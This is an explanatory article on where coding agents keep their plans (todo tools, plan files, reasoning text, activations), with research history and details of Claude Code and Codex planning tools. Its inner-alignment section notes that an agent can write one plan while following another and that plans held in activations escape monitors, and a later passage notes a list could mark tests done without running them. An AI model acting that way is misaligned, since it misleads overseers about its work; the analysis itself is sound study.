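# How coding agents plan in writing: todo lists, plan files and notes, and what training does to the habit

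## Where an agent's plan can be held

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code with little supervision until it has finished a task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin. On long tasks, such agents often write down what they mean to do. They may use a todo list (a short list of steps with a status for each), a plan file (the goal, steps, checks and decisions) or a progress note for a later session.

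Researchers were prompting models to write out intermediate steps by 2021. Makers of coding agents built todo lists into their products in 2025, and in 2026 Claude Code stopped giving its newest models a todo tool by default. Over the same period, developers took up agentic reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outcome of many-step tasks done with tools. This training could strengthen the habit of written planning, shift the planning into the text a model writes to itself before acting, or make the writing unnecessary by teaching the network to plan without it. Telling these effects apart requires knowing what an agent can carry from one step to the next, which depends a good deal on the software around the model.

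### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the machine and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code. Researchers usually call the tool's output an observation, so one turn consists of reasoning, an action and an observation.

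A model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a task, so the model has information from earlier in the task only if the harness sends it again. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and determines what text it receives at each turn. Codex's harness includes a planning tool named update_plan, which takes a plan and, optionally, an explanation.

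Every turn adds text to the prompt, bringing it closer to the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and both the input and the model's output count towards it. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists one million tokens for its current models and 200,000 for older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

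Compaction, one of the two main ways a harness can continue when the context window fills, replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary so that the same session can go on. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version in which the model writes the summary once the input passes a set threshold, and later requests drop everything before the summary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then reloads up to five recently modified files, but includes only the path for a file over 5,000 tokens. After compaction, the context may therefore contain the path to a long plan file but not the plan itself.

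A context reset is more drastic, because the harness clears the window and starts a fresh session from files or a handoff note. Anthropic described the difficulty in a post that VentureBeat quoted: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". An engineer at Anthropic nevertheless found resets necessary with Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction did not fix this. Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, and the engineer dropped the resets.

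### Three places for a plan

An external plan is text in a tool or a file that the agent can read again later. It lasts as long as whatever stores it. A file on disk remains across sessions, but a todo list that exists only as an old tool call is part of the conversation and can be lost when the conversation is compacted.

Reasoning text is what the model writes to itself before acting. It lasts no longer than the context window, and sometimes it is removed sooner. On most models before Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's interface strips old reasoning from the conversation when the user sends a new message. On most later models, it keeps the reasoning by default. On models that strip it, a plan written only in reasoning text is lost at the user's next message, while a todo list in a tool call stays. The change in default makes reasoning text a safer place to leave a plan, regardless of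 any effect of training.

If an agent has a plan it hasn't written down, the plan is in its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Internal planning means representing and choosing future steps there without writing them down. People often loosely describe this as planning "inside the weights". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses "weights" for the layer that holds the knowledge, regularities and habits of reasoning that training has compressed into a model. The ability to plan belongs in that layer, but a particular plan, such as one to rename a function in one company's repository, cannot be there, because the weights do not change during the task and thousands of unrelated sessions share them.

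### What survives a reset

The case for writing plans down can be put in symbols. Let h be everything in the conversation so far. The model draws its next action a from a probability distribution π(a | h). After a reset it draws from

π(a | m, files)

where m is the retained text (the instructions, the request and any summary or handoff note) and "files" stands for whatever the agent can still read from disk. Now take two different histories that leave behind the same m and the same files. In one, the agent spent an hour learning that an approach fails; in the other it never tried it. The distribution over the next action is identical in both. Anything that nobody wrote down, and that the agent cannot recover from the repository, is lost, and no amount of training changes this, because the argument concerns only what goes into the function.

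*FoldAct* (2025), a method for training search agents, quantifies the loss. In the notation above, it penalises D_KL(π(· | m) ‖ π(· | h)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they match. A summary is good in this sense if it leaves the agent's choices as they would have been with the full history, even if it is incomplete.

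Material on disk helps only if the agent reads it. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed bulky old tool outputs from the context window, stored the originals and gave models a tool to retrieve them. The models never used the tool in 36 of the 64 settings that included it, and accuracy was no higher than when the outputs were discarded.

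The other is that m need not be readable text. Codex's current compaction returns an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, preserves "the model's latent understanding of the original conversation"; he does not explain what it encodes. In *REMORY*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to turn the history into at most 4,096 vectors, which the harness appends after the ordinary summary. On a benchmark of business workflows, the score of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 35.5 to 45.3, averaged over five runs. In a separate test on long document collections, using the same extra space for more summary text left the score at 39.8, while the vectors raised it to 43.4, level with the score from the full documents. So summaries can omit things that matter, and a longer summary may not restore them. The rule that only text survives applies to ordinary harnesses, but not to all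 possible ones.

Within a single context window, a model could also hold part of its plan in the vectors it computes for each token at every layer, since later tokens draw on them. For example, when the model writes "I'll start with the parser", the vectors at those words could also encode the two unstated steps that come after the parser, and the model could use them a hundred tool calls later. Providers cache these vectors to avoid recomputing them, but the cache is not a separate memory, because with fixed weights the same text reproduces the same vectors, apart from rounding. When compaction removes the text, it also removes the vectors computed from it.

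### A task of 600,000 tokens

Take a migration that produces 600,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and output in a 200,000-token window. Assume that instructions and tool definitions occupy 15,000 tokens, that the harness compacts at 180,000, that each summary runs to 5,000, and ignore reloaded files. The first stretch has room for 165,000 tokens of new work and each later one for 160,000, so the task needs three compactions:

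165,000 + 160,000 + 160,000 + 115,000 = 600,000

At the end, the model's context contains the last 115,000 tokens word for word and the other 485,000 summarized in 5,000 tokens. The earliest work has been summarized three times, with each new summary made partly from the previous one.

Suppose that at token 40,000 the agent worked out that it must change twelve call sites but leave one public function alone, because a mobile app depends on it. If this was only in its reasoning text, it has to survive all three summaries. If each summary independently has a 90% chance of keeping it, the probability that it survives is 0.9³, or about 73%. An unwritten intention in the activations is lost at the first compaction, except for its effects on what the agent wrote or did. A plan file keeps the point for certain, though the agent must still open it. Even without a plan file, the agent can search the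 repository to find which of the twelve call sites still need changing, but the search won't show why it must leave the public function alone.

The whole job fits in a one-million-token window, so the agent doesn't have to summarize it. The memory argument applies to every model, but it matters only when the work outgrows the window, and windows have grown fivefold.

### Four uses of a written plan

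The argument above covers one use of a written plan, which is as memory. Zhou and colleagues add the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's point that a shopping list replaces the problem of recalling the items with the easier one of recognising them, without enlarging anyone's memory. Similarly, it is easier for an agent to read "step 4: update the tests" than to reconstruct step 4 from a long transcript.

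A written plan can also help a model attend to its goal while the goal is still in the context window. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall information less accurately as the window fills, partly because the number of relationships between tokens grows with the square of the context's length. Earlier Claude models could also be more likely to follow instructions at the end of the window than at the start, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Rewriting a todo list every few steps puts a fresh copy of the goal near the end. Fan and colleagues' harness automatically appends the current plan to the model's input at each turn and leaves that copy out of the stored history so that outdated versions don't accumulate.

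A third use is coordination between agents. When a lead agent hands research to a sub-agent with its own context window, the two share neither reasoning text nor activations, so they have to exchange information through messages or files. The Anthropic engineer who dropped context resets ran a planner, a builder and an evaluator that communicated through files. After moving to Opus 4.6, the engineer was able to stop dividing the work into short periods but kept the planner, because without it the builder started work with no specification and produced a less complete application. This evidence comes from one developer's experience with a few builds, without a controlled test.

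Finally, a plan can be displayed on the screen as a list, so that a person can see what the agent is about to do and has the chance to stop it. The list is useful for this even if the model gets no benefit from it. Codex users particularly need such a list, because the harness receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block.

Larger context windows reduce the need for a written plan as memory, and better recall over long inputs reduces the need for it as a reminder. Neither has much effect on its use for coordination or display. Fan and colleagues found that with no management of the window, 78.7% of runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, overflowed a 32,000-token budget, but only 8.7% overflowed a 128,000-token one. Few runs at the larger budget need the plan as memory, so removing the plan tool there and holding everything else fixed (an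 ablation) mostly tests the plan's value as a reminder.

### Three hypotheses about training

One hypothesis is that training on long tasks strengthens external plans. If the training includes compaction or resets, an agent that keeps poor notes would fail later and earn less reward. *ACM* (2026) describes one such method, SUPO, which summarises past turns during training and computes the reward objective over the summarised runs, so that the model learns to act on summaries. The pressure to keep good notes is missing when every training task fits in one context window.

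The second hypothesis is that planning moves into reasoning text, which needs no tool call and is kept for longer by newer models. The third is that planning moves into activations, because writing uses tokens and time, and there is less need to write out the next steps if the network can work them out when they are needed. The hypotheses' predictions differ most clearly when an experimenter removes one of the places where a plan can be held.

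| Where planning goes | What the agent writes | Removing the plan tool | Removing earlier reasoning text | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External plans | More and better plans, without a prompt to write them | Does more harm than before training | Does little harm while the plan remains | Steps appear mainly once the model has read the plan |
| Reasoning text | Fewer plan updates; steps and statuses turn up in the reasoning | Does little harm | Does serious harm | Steps appear mainly once the reasoning has stated them |
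| Activations | Less of both | Does little harm | Does little harm | Researchers can detect unwritten later steps, and altering them changes later actions |

A fall in the number of todo lists fits both the second and the third hypothesis, but it could also mean that the tasks have become easy for the model or that the developer changed the instructions. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, its standing instructions, for its newest models. The old prompt told the model not to create planning documents unless the user asked, so a change in how many plan files these models write may have nothing to do with training.

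More than one hypothesis can be true, because they compete mainly within a single context window. In an ordinary harness, only writing and the state of the repository survive a context reset, so a model that had moved all its planning into activations should do badly after a reset unless it also left notes.

### Why the location matters for inner alignment

Inner alignment is the problem of whether a trained model pursues the goal its developers trained it for. Theories of mesa-optimization deal with a trained model that itself optimizes for a goal, using a search procedure that it learned in training and that runs in its activations. An external plan lets a person or a monitoring program read some of an agent's reasoning about its goals and how to reach them before the commands run. Reasoning text gives a similar view to anyone who can see it unencrypted. An overseer would need interpretability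 methods, the tools for working out what a network's internal numbers represent, to read a plan held in the activations. Researchers have so far used these methods to find planning only in limited cases.

A readable plan is limited evidence of how an agent plans, because the agent can write one plan and follow another, and a network could search internally and write down only the result. Resets do force the agent to keep anything it needs later in some form that people can inspect. Memory vectors like those of Xia and colleagues would loosen that constraint, though nobody has shown that they contain plans.

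## Plans written because the prompt asked for them, 2021 to 2024

Language models in 2021 could write a short program correctly and then fail to predict its output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that part of the problem was the network's fixed number of layers, which gives a model no extra computation for a harder question. They had the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. Each token written there adds another pass through the network, and the model can refer back to the written results instead of having to hold them all in its activations.

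One task was to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The model writes the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) in a scratchpad, then adds them up. A model with 137 billion parameters, given four worked examples in its prompt, got 8.8% of the answers right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it used the scratchpad. A smaller model fine-tuned on such problems scored 31.8% without the scratchpad and 50.7% with it.

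A scratchpad of this kind holds the state of a calculation rather than a plan. The researchers chose the procedure, and the model carried it out, using the earlier lines to write each new one. To test whether practice with a scratchpad would let a model do without one, they took models that had learned to add with a scratchpad and trained them further to give the sum directly. These models did not do significantly better than models that had never used a scratchpad. The improvement therefore depended on writing out the steps, and the procedure had not moved into the activations. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that training moves planning into the activations, because the test covered only one arithmetic task and models that learned by imitating correct examples.

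By 2022 researchers were getting a similar benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no fine-tuning. The prompt includes a few problems with the reasoning written out, and the model follows the pattern. Neither method checks the model's work. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing in a scratchpad ensures that each written state follows from the one before.

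### ReAct: thoughts between actions

A model that can act gets some of that checking from the results of its actions. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to alternate between written thoughts and actions such as a search or a move in a game. A thought is only added to the context, so it affects the task only because the model reads it again at every later step. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the model used thoughts to split the goal into subgoals, track which were finished and guess where an object might be.

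To measure what the thoughts contributed, the researchers deleted them from the example games in the prompt and left the actions in place. On 134 new ALFWorld games, the best of six prompts with thoughts succeeded 71% of the time, against 45% for the best without. Even the worst prompt with thoughts reached 48%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success fell from 40.0% to 30.1% without thoughts. A version that allowed only thoughts about the current state and what remained to be done reached 53% on ALFWorld, so much of the benefit seems to have come from what it left out, which was breaking down the goal and guessing where things were. The gain was far smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take a few Wikipedia searches each, where the model scored 27.4% with thoughts and 25.7% without.

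*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation and attributes the performance to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task. In its experiments, even swapping in synonyms could disrupt the results. Yao and colleagues built both sets of prompts from the same games, so resemblance alone can't explain the gap between 71% and 45%. The model may still have used the thoughts in the examples more as a template to copy than as reasoning.

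ReAct agents also got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Reasoning errors, including these loops, made up 47% of ReAct's sampled failures on HotpotQA, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting. Coding agents kept the cycle of reasoning, action and observation, but their harnesses replaced the worked examples with tool definitions and structured tool calls.

### Plan-and-Solve: the plan before the answer

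ReAct left the model to decide when to plan. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked for the whole plan first, replacing the usual instruction, "Let's think step by step", with one telling the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. The model writes the plan at the top of its answer and draws on it while writing the rest, but the plan isn't saved afterwards. Because the model takes no actions, it never has to revise the plan in response to results.

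On six sets of mathematics problems, GPT-3's average accuracy was 72.9% with the plan instruction and 70.4% with the older instruction. A longer version, which also told the model to extract the variables and calculate intermediate values, reached 76.7%. In a sample of 100 problems, the number of answers with a missing step fell from 12 with the older instruction to 10 with the plan instruction and 7 with the longer version. The number that misread the question hardly changed.

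Asking for a plan raised the score by 2.5 points, and wording could matter as much. On one set of 254 algebra questions, the model scored 42.9% with one phrasing of the longer instruction and 46.0% with another. Wang and colleagues also found a plan in 90 of 100 sampled outputs. They read this as a sign of strong planning ability, but it is better evidence that the model followed instructions, since the prompt had asked for a plan. Later agents separated the plan from the answer so that a person could change the plan before the work began.

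### Reflexion: notes for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carried the model's writing over from one attempt to the next. An agent tries a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and if it fails the model writes a short criticism of what went wrong. The harness usually keeps between one and three of these criticisms and puts them in the prompt for the next attempt. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, lost track of the lamp and failed. It then wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and the second attempt succeeded.

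The programming experiments tested the criticism separately from the test results that prompted it. On 50 hard problems in Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With tests that it wrote itself and stored criticism, it solved 68%. Without the criticism, it solved 60% again. With the criticism but no tests, it solved 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its code was already right and made harmful edits. The 68% and 52% scores each differ from the 60% baseline by four problems, so the results are only suggestive.

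Poor tests also lowered Reflexion's results. On a set of easier Python problems, 16% of the solutions that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On WebShop, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its notes weren't helping.

Retrying from scratch works better for a game that can be reset than for a half-finished change to a company's code. Coding agents turned more to progress notes that help them continue one piece of work, but researchers still use the original design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines it with ReAct and stores at most three reflections.

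### Voyager: choosing the next task

In the experiments so far, a person set the task. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead gave GPT-4 the open-ended aim of discovering as many things as possible in Minecraft. Before each new task, the harness showed GPT-4 its inventory, its surroundings and lists of completed and failed tasks, and GPT-4 proposed what to try next, a process the paper calls the automatic curriculum. GPT-4 then wrote a program to do the task, and a second GPT-4 judged whether it had worked. The harness stored each program that passed in a skill library with a description, and retrieved the five most relevant programs for each later task.

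Replacing the curriculum with a random order of tasks cut the number of different items discovered by 93%. This comparison is harsh because most tools in the game require earlier ones, and it tests the order of the tasks more than the value of writing them down. A hand-designed curriculum is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than GPT-4's, which could respond to the agent's situation. Removing the second GPT-4's check cut discoveries by 73%. Without the skill library, the agent progressed at first and then levelled off.

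Voyager's curriculum sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword, which does not exist in Minecraft. If four rounds of programming failed, the harness requested a different task, so one bad task could not hold up the agent indefinitely. In coding agents, a repository's tests can now do part of the checking for which Voyager used a second model.

### BabyAGI and AutoGPT: the task queue

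Two open-source programs made planning agents popular in the spring of 2023. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, ran a queue of tasks:

1. Take the first task from the list and have the model do it.
2. Store the result.
3. Ask the model for new tasks, given the objective and the result.
4. Ask the model to put the list in order, and start again.

AutoGPT likewise split a goal into subgoals but pursued them in a ReAct-style loop, with tools such as web search.

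The queue's design makes its failures predictable. If the list starts with L tasks and each finished task adds k new ones on average, its length after n tasks is L + n(k − 1). Starting from one task, with three new ones each time, the list has 21 entries after ten tasks. It shrinks only if k is below one, and a model asked for new tasks will usually supply some. Steps repeat when the prompt for new tasks doesn't show the model everything it has already done. The model can declare the objective met, but it has no independent way to check.

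Measurements of AutoGPT come partly from people building alternatives. To compare it with Voyager, Wang and colleagues wrote their own Minecraft version of AutoGPT, with no check of success and no skill library. It made iron tools in all three runs but took 135 rounds of prompting on average, against 21 for Voyager, and it never made diamond tools. Similar adaptations of ReAct and Reflexion never made even wooden tools, so dividing the goal into subgoals, as AutoGPT does, did help. When the researchers gave AutoGPT Voyager's skill library, it completed some new tasks it had previously failed. *AutoGen* (2023), which presents a rival framework, reports difficulty getting AutoGPT to follow the instructions for a set of browser tasks.

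*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested Auto-GPT-style agents on WebShop and ALFWorld. The agents performed significantly better when they also received suggestions from a small model trained on examples of the task. Training evidently supplied something that writing out subgoals had not. Later agents replaced the separate queue manager with a list that the working model edits itself, as with Claude Code's TodoWrite tool in 2025.

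### MemGPT: moving text in and out of the window

Long lists and histories soon outgrew the context window, which was about 8,000 tokens for the original GPT-4. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrowed a solution from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. When the prompt reaches, say, 70% of the window, the harness inserts a warning, and the model can save important facts by calling a function. When the window is full, the harness removes a batch of old messages, such as half a window's worth, and updates a running summary to cover them. The full messages stay in a database, which the model can search to bring text back into the window.

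The researchers tested this by asking GPT-4 about details from earlier conversations. It answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary and 92.5% when it could search the originals through MemGPT. In another test, the model had to follow a chain of look-ups, where each answer was the key to the next. GPT-4's accuracy fell to zero by three links without MemGPT, but with MemGPT it had not dropped at four.

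Both tests reward retrieval directly, because the answer is a specific item in the store. A coding agent often has nothing prompting it to search, which may be why Fan and colleagues' models rarely retrieved outputs removed from their context windows. MemGPT's agents often stopped paging through search results before reaching the document they needed. The tests also covered conversations and documents rather than plans or code.

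The running summary closely resembles today's compaction. Larger context windows have made this kind of paging unnecessary for many tasks. *MemOS* (2025) dismisses memory editing through tools as a patch and proposes a fuller system with version management and access control. Other researchers used reinforcement learning to teach models what to store.

### Devin and SWE-agent

Cognition launched Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer that made a step-by-step plan and showed it to the user. Yuan and Chen report in *Cognition*, a profile published by the venture firm Contrary, that Devin resolved 13.9% of the issues it attempted on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub. GPT-4 resolved 1.7% and Claude 2 resolved 4.8%. But Devin also had a command line, an editor and a browser, so these figures don't show how much the plan helped.

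*SWE-agent* (2024), from a group at Princeton, describes a coding agent with no separate planner. At each step its model wrote a thought and a command, much as in ReAct. The researchers focused on the commands and on how the results were shown to the model. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) says this interface significantly improved the agent's ability to find its way around a repository, edit code and run tests. Better tools could therefore explain some of what observers might have attributed to Devin's planning.

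Cognition kept the plan and gave users more control over it. Devin 2.0, released in April 2025, let them edit or approve a detailed plan before work began.

### Prompted habits and trained ones

In nearly all of these experiments, the weights stayed fixed and the model wrote plans because a prompt or harness called for them. Devin may be an exception. Yuan and Chen report that its founders hoped to combine models like GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, but that early versions relied on existing models such as GPT-4 Turbo. They do not explain how the first version learned to plan.

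How well a prompting method works can depend on the model. Reflexion raised GPT-4 from 80% to 91% on a set of Python problems but left a weaker open model, starchat-beta, at 26%. A little training can also change the results. When Yao and colleagues tried ReAct on two smaller models, it did worst of the four prompting methods they compared. After they fine-tuned those models on 3,000 successful transcripts, ReAct did best. The fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters even beat a prompted model with 62 billion, whichever prompting method the larger model used.

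That fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce transcripts that already contained thoughts, so it couldn't show whether a model would keep writing thoughts if it were rewarded only for success. Reinforcement learning on long tasks leaves the model freer to write more, less or nothing. Nye and colleagues had proposed something close to this in 2021, rewarding a model for correct answers and reducing the reward as the scratchpad gets longer. A model trained that way would earn the most by writing only what it needed, or nothing if it could work out the answer in its activations.

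## Todo lists built into coding agents in 2025

In 2025 coding agents gave the model a planning tool. The model fills in a list of steps in a fixed format, and the harness displays the list to the user. As in the earlier experiments, the model used the tool largely because a prompt told it to. *Initial planning tool*, the change that added update_plan to OpenAI's Codex, included new instructions on when to call it. The developer said the wording still needed work but "causes the model to use the new planning_tool".

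### How TodoWrite works

Claude Code's tool was called TodoWrite. The team added it because the model needed a list to stay on track, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026). The model calls the tool with a list of items, and Anthropic's reference for developers gives each item three fields:

- content, which describes the task
- status, which is pending, in_progress or completed
- activeForm, which describes the task as something under way

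Spring AI Community's *TodoWriteTools*, an open-source imitation of the tool, gives "Run tests" as an example of the first description and "Running tests" as an example of the second, activeForm. A program can show activeForm while the item is in progress, which helps the person watching but adds nothing to the plan.

An item starts as pending, moves to in_progress when work on it begins and ends as completed. Anthropic's *Todo Lists* explains that every call rewrites the full list, even to tick off one item. This makes revision easy, because any call can add, reorder or drop items, but the model can also lose or reword an item by accident. The items have no identifiers, so the harness cannot tell a reworded item from a new one. An earlier version may have had identifiers, priorities and a separate tool for reading the list, according to *Claude Code Todo Tool Workflow*. That is weak evidence,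 because the description came from Claude when a user asked about its tools.

The documented reply to a TodoWrite call contains a short message, the total number of items and the number with each of the three statuses, but not the list itself. When the model refers to its plan ten steps later, it is reading the text it wrote as input to the call, unless the harness has inserted another copy.

Anthropic says lists suit tasks with three or more distinct actions, requests that contain several tasks, longer operations where progress is worth tracking, and cases where the user asks for a list. Claude Code's prompt contained more detailed rules. Anthropic doesn't publish that prompt, but parts of it are visible while the program runs, as *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) explains, and users have captured it. One capture, *Claude Code System Prompt*, includes an example in which the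 model runs a build, finds ten type errors and writes ten items. It marks the first item as in progress, fixes the error, marks the item as completed and goes on to the second.

Spring AI Community's version adds a "critical rule" that exactly one task can be in progress at any time. The format of Claude Code's tool has no such limit and would accept a list with every item in progress, or none. It also has no field for evidence that a task is finished. The model could mark "Run tests" as completed without having run them, and the counts in the reply would include it. The list is the model's own account of its progress, and is only as reliable as the model's habit of following the instructions.

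### Reminders every five turns

The Claude Code team often saw Claude forget what it had to do, even when it had a list. They changed the harness to insert a reminder of the goal every five turns, whether or not Claude had updated its list in the meantime.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the same problem in OpenDev, an open-source agent. Over a long session, the instructions given at the start have less and less influence, which Bui calls "instruction fade-out". To counter this, OpenDev's harness inserts reminders in response to particular events rather than at a fixed interval, so that guidance appears next to the decision it concerns. Bui presents this as a lesson from building the system, not as an experimental result.

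### Manus and the end of the context

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), published by the builders of the general-purpose agent Manus, explains why repeating a todo list might help. A typical Manus task takes around 50 tool calls. On complex tasks, the agent creates a file named todo.md and rewrites it as it goes, checking off finished items. Each rewrite puts a new copy of the list at the end of the context, which Ji believes keeps the model's attention on its goals and stops it from drifting off topic.

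Ji's explanation relies on a finding known as "lost in the middle". *Six Context Engineering Techniques That Make Manus Work in Production* (Pan, 2026) summarises it as models giving more attention to information near the beginning and end of the context window than to information in between. Researchers have measured effects of this kind, but those effects don't show that rewriting a list keeps an agent on its task. That claim is the builders' explanation, and Ji gives no measurements comparing Manus with and without todo.md.

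The explanation also fits some parts of a plan better than others. Pan suggests that in a 50-step task, the early goals can become effectively invisible by step 30. But the user's original request stays near the beginning of the window, where attention should be fairly strong if the pattern holds. A decision the agent made at step 12 is more likely to be overlooked, because by step 30 it has a lot of text on both sides. Repetition should therefore help more with plans made or changed during the work than with the request itself, except in models that favour instructions at the end of the window over those at the start, as Anthropic said some earlier Claude models could.

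Rewriting the list could also help, regardless of its position in the context, because the model has to work out which steps it has finished and which comes next. An experimenter could separate this effect from that of position by having the harness copy an unchanged list to the end of the context at every turn. The copy should help as much as a list the model writes itself if the benefit comes from position, and much less if it comes from writing.

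Writing a new list instead of editing the old one can save money. Providers charge less for text they have already processed, but a change early in the prompt forces them to process everything after it again. For Claude Sonnet, Ji gives prices of $0.30 per million tokens for cached input and $3 for uncached. Adding a new copy at the end leaves the cached text unchanged, though outdated lists stay in the history. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a follow-up to Ji's article, Schmid (2025) reports that Manus's harness had developed further by December, so todo.md is best read as the design of July 2025.

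### Codex's update_plan

The tool in Codex is simpler than TodoWrite. Each item has a step and a status, with the same three statuses, and the model can attach an explanation to the whole list. The first version of the instructions set out when to call it:

1. At the start of the task, send a short list of one-sentence steps.
2. After finishing a step, mark it as completed and the next one as in progress.
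3. If the plan needs to change, send the revised steps with an explanation.
4. When everything is done, send the list with every step completed.

The instructions also told the model never to plan anything it could not do, such as merging its own pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). They required exactly one step to be in progress until the work was finished, whereas the tool's description allows at most one.

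In AGCodex, a fork of Codex, the function behind the planning tool (in *plan_tool.rs*) checks that it can parse the model's input, passes the list to the display and returns "Plan updated". It does not check how many steps are in progress. According to a comment above the function, it "doesn't do anything useful" for the model beyond forcing it to come up with a plan and write it down, and the effect on performance is "TBD".

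*app-server-protocol* (2025), a page from a fork of the Codex repository, records a change of 21 October 2025 that removed the setting for turning on Codex's planning tool and made the tool permanently available to every user. Instructions in the prompt still governed when the model should use it. In *agcodex-core 0.1.0*, another file from the fork, the reasons for making a plan include steps that depend on one another, ambiguous requests, and extra steps that the model discovers and plans to finish before replying to the user.

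OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, written for GPT-5.3-Codex, later added that the model should skip the planning tool for roughly the easiest 25% of tasks and should never make a plan with a single step. Before finishing, the model has to mark every intention it has stated as done, blocked or cancelled. The tool has no status for blocked or cancelled steps, so the model has to explain those in words or remove them from the list.

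The guide also advises developers to remove prompts that ask the model to announce a plan at the start, because these can make it stop before the work is done. A likely reason is that a final message ends the agent loop, so sending the plan as a message can end the task early, while a tool call returns control to the model. In its recommended prompt, OpenAI keeps the planning tool and tells the model to put its plans there without also describing them in a message.

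It's hard to tell from these documents how much of the habit came from training by this point. The guide recommends OpenAI's own update_plan over substitutes because it "should be most performant". It makes a similar recommendation for the file-editing tool because OpenAI trained the model on that exact format. OpenAI may have trained the model on update_plan too, but the guide doesn't say so.

### A refactor in seven calls

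Suppose a repository contains three copies of a function that parses dates, and a user asks an agent to merge them into one. The agent plans four steps. While switching the callers to the new function, it notices that an export script sometimes passes a blank date. One of the old copies accepted blank dates, but the new function rejects them, so the agent adds a fifth step. If it follows the first Codex instructions exactly, the list changes as follows.

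| Call | What has just happened | Find the copies | Write a shared parser | Switch the callers | Accept blank dates | Run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task starts | in progress | pending | pending | not listed | pending |
| 2 | The agent has found the copies | completed | in progress | pending | not listed | pending |
| 3 | The parser is written | completed | completed | in progress | not listed | pending |
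| 4 | The agent notices the blank dates | completed | completed | in progress | pending | pending |
| 5 | The callers use the new parser | completed | completed | completed | in progress | pending |
| 6 | Blank dates work | completed | completed | completed | completed | in progress |
| 7 | The tests pass | completed | completed | completed | completed | completed |

The original four steps would have needed five calls, one to create the list and one after each step. The discovery adds two more, one to insert the new step and one to complete it. With n steps at the start, d discovered later and r separate revisions, the number of calls is

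1 + n + d + r = 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7

The agent could make one fewer call by adding the new step when it marks "Switch the callers" as completed, but it would have to keep track of the blank dates until then. Later Codex instructions also let the model mark every step as completed at once if it finishes them in a single pass, which would reduce the original plan to two calls.

None of these calls reads or edits any code. If the refactor otherwise takes 25 tool calls, the list accounts for 7 out of 32, or about 22%. But the list takes up little of the context window. The first three calls contain four items each and the other four contain five, for a total of 32 items. At an assumed 20 tokens per item, that is 640 tokens, or about 0.3% of a 200,000-token window.

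The time that list updates add depends on how the model makes the calls. A call made on its own requires another query to the model, with the whole conversation as input. OpenAI therefore recommends prompting the model to send list updates in parallel with other tool calls where it can. Each update repeats every item, so its length grows in proportion to the list. If the model makes one update after each step and the steps never change, a list of n steps takes n + 1 calls and n(n + 1) written items. The ten type errors in Claude Code's example would then take 11 calls and 110 items.

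In return, from call 4 onwards the agent has a written record of the blank dates. It noticed the problem while doing other work, and without the list it would have to remember it in its reasoning text or activations until it had switched the remaining callers. A capable model would probably manage that in a task this short.

### Plan mode

A todo list shows the user what the agent is doing but does not make the agent wait for approval. In plan mode, the agent may read the code and propose a plan, but it may not change anything until the user approves. Claude Code offered this mode alongside TodoWrite. When the plan was ready, the model called a tool named ExitPlanMode with the plan as its input, and the harness asked the user to approve it.

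Claude Code used a text reminder to restrict what the model could do in plan mode. In a version from October 2025, captured in *Claude Code System Prompt for v2.0.14*, the reminder said that the model must not make edits, run any tool that isn't read-only or otherwise change the system, and that this took precedence over any other instructions. Ronacher (2025), a programmer who examined how plan mode worked, found that by December Claude wrote the plan to a markdown file in a special folder, with no structure beyond its text. The ban on edits therefore had to make an exception for the plan file.

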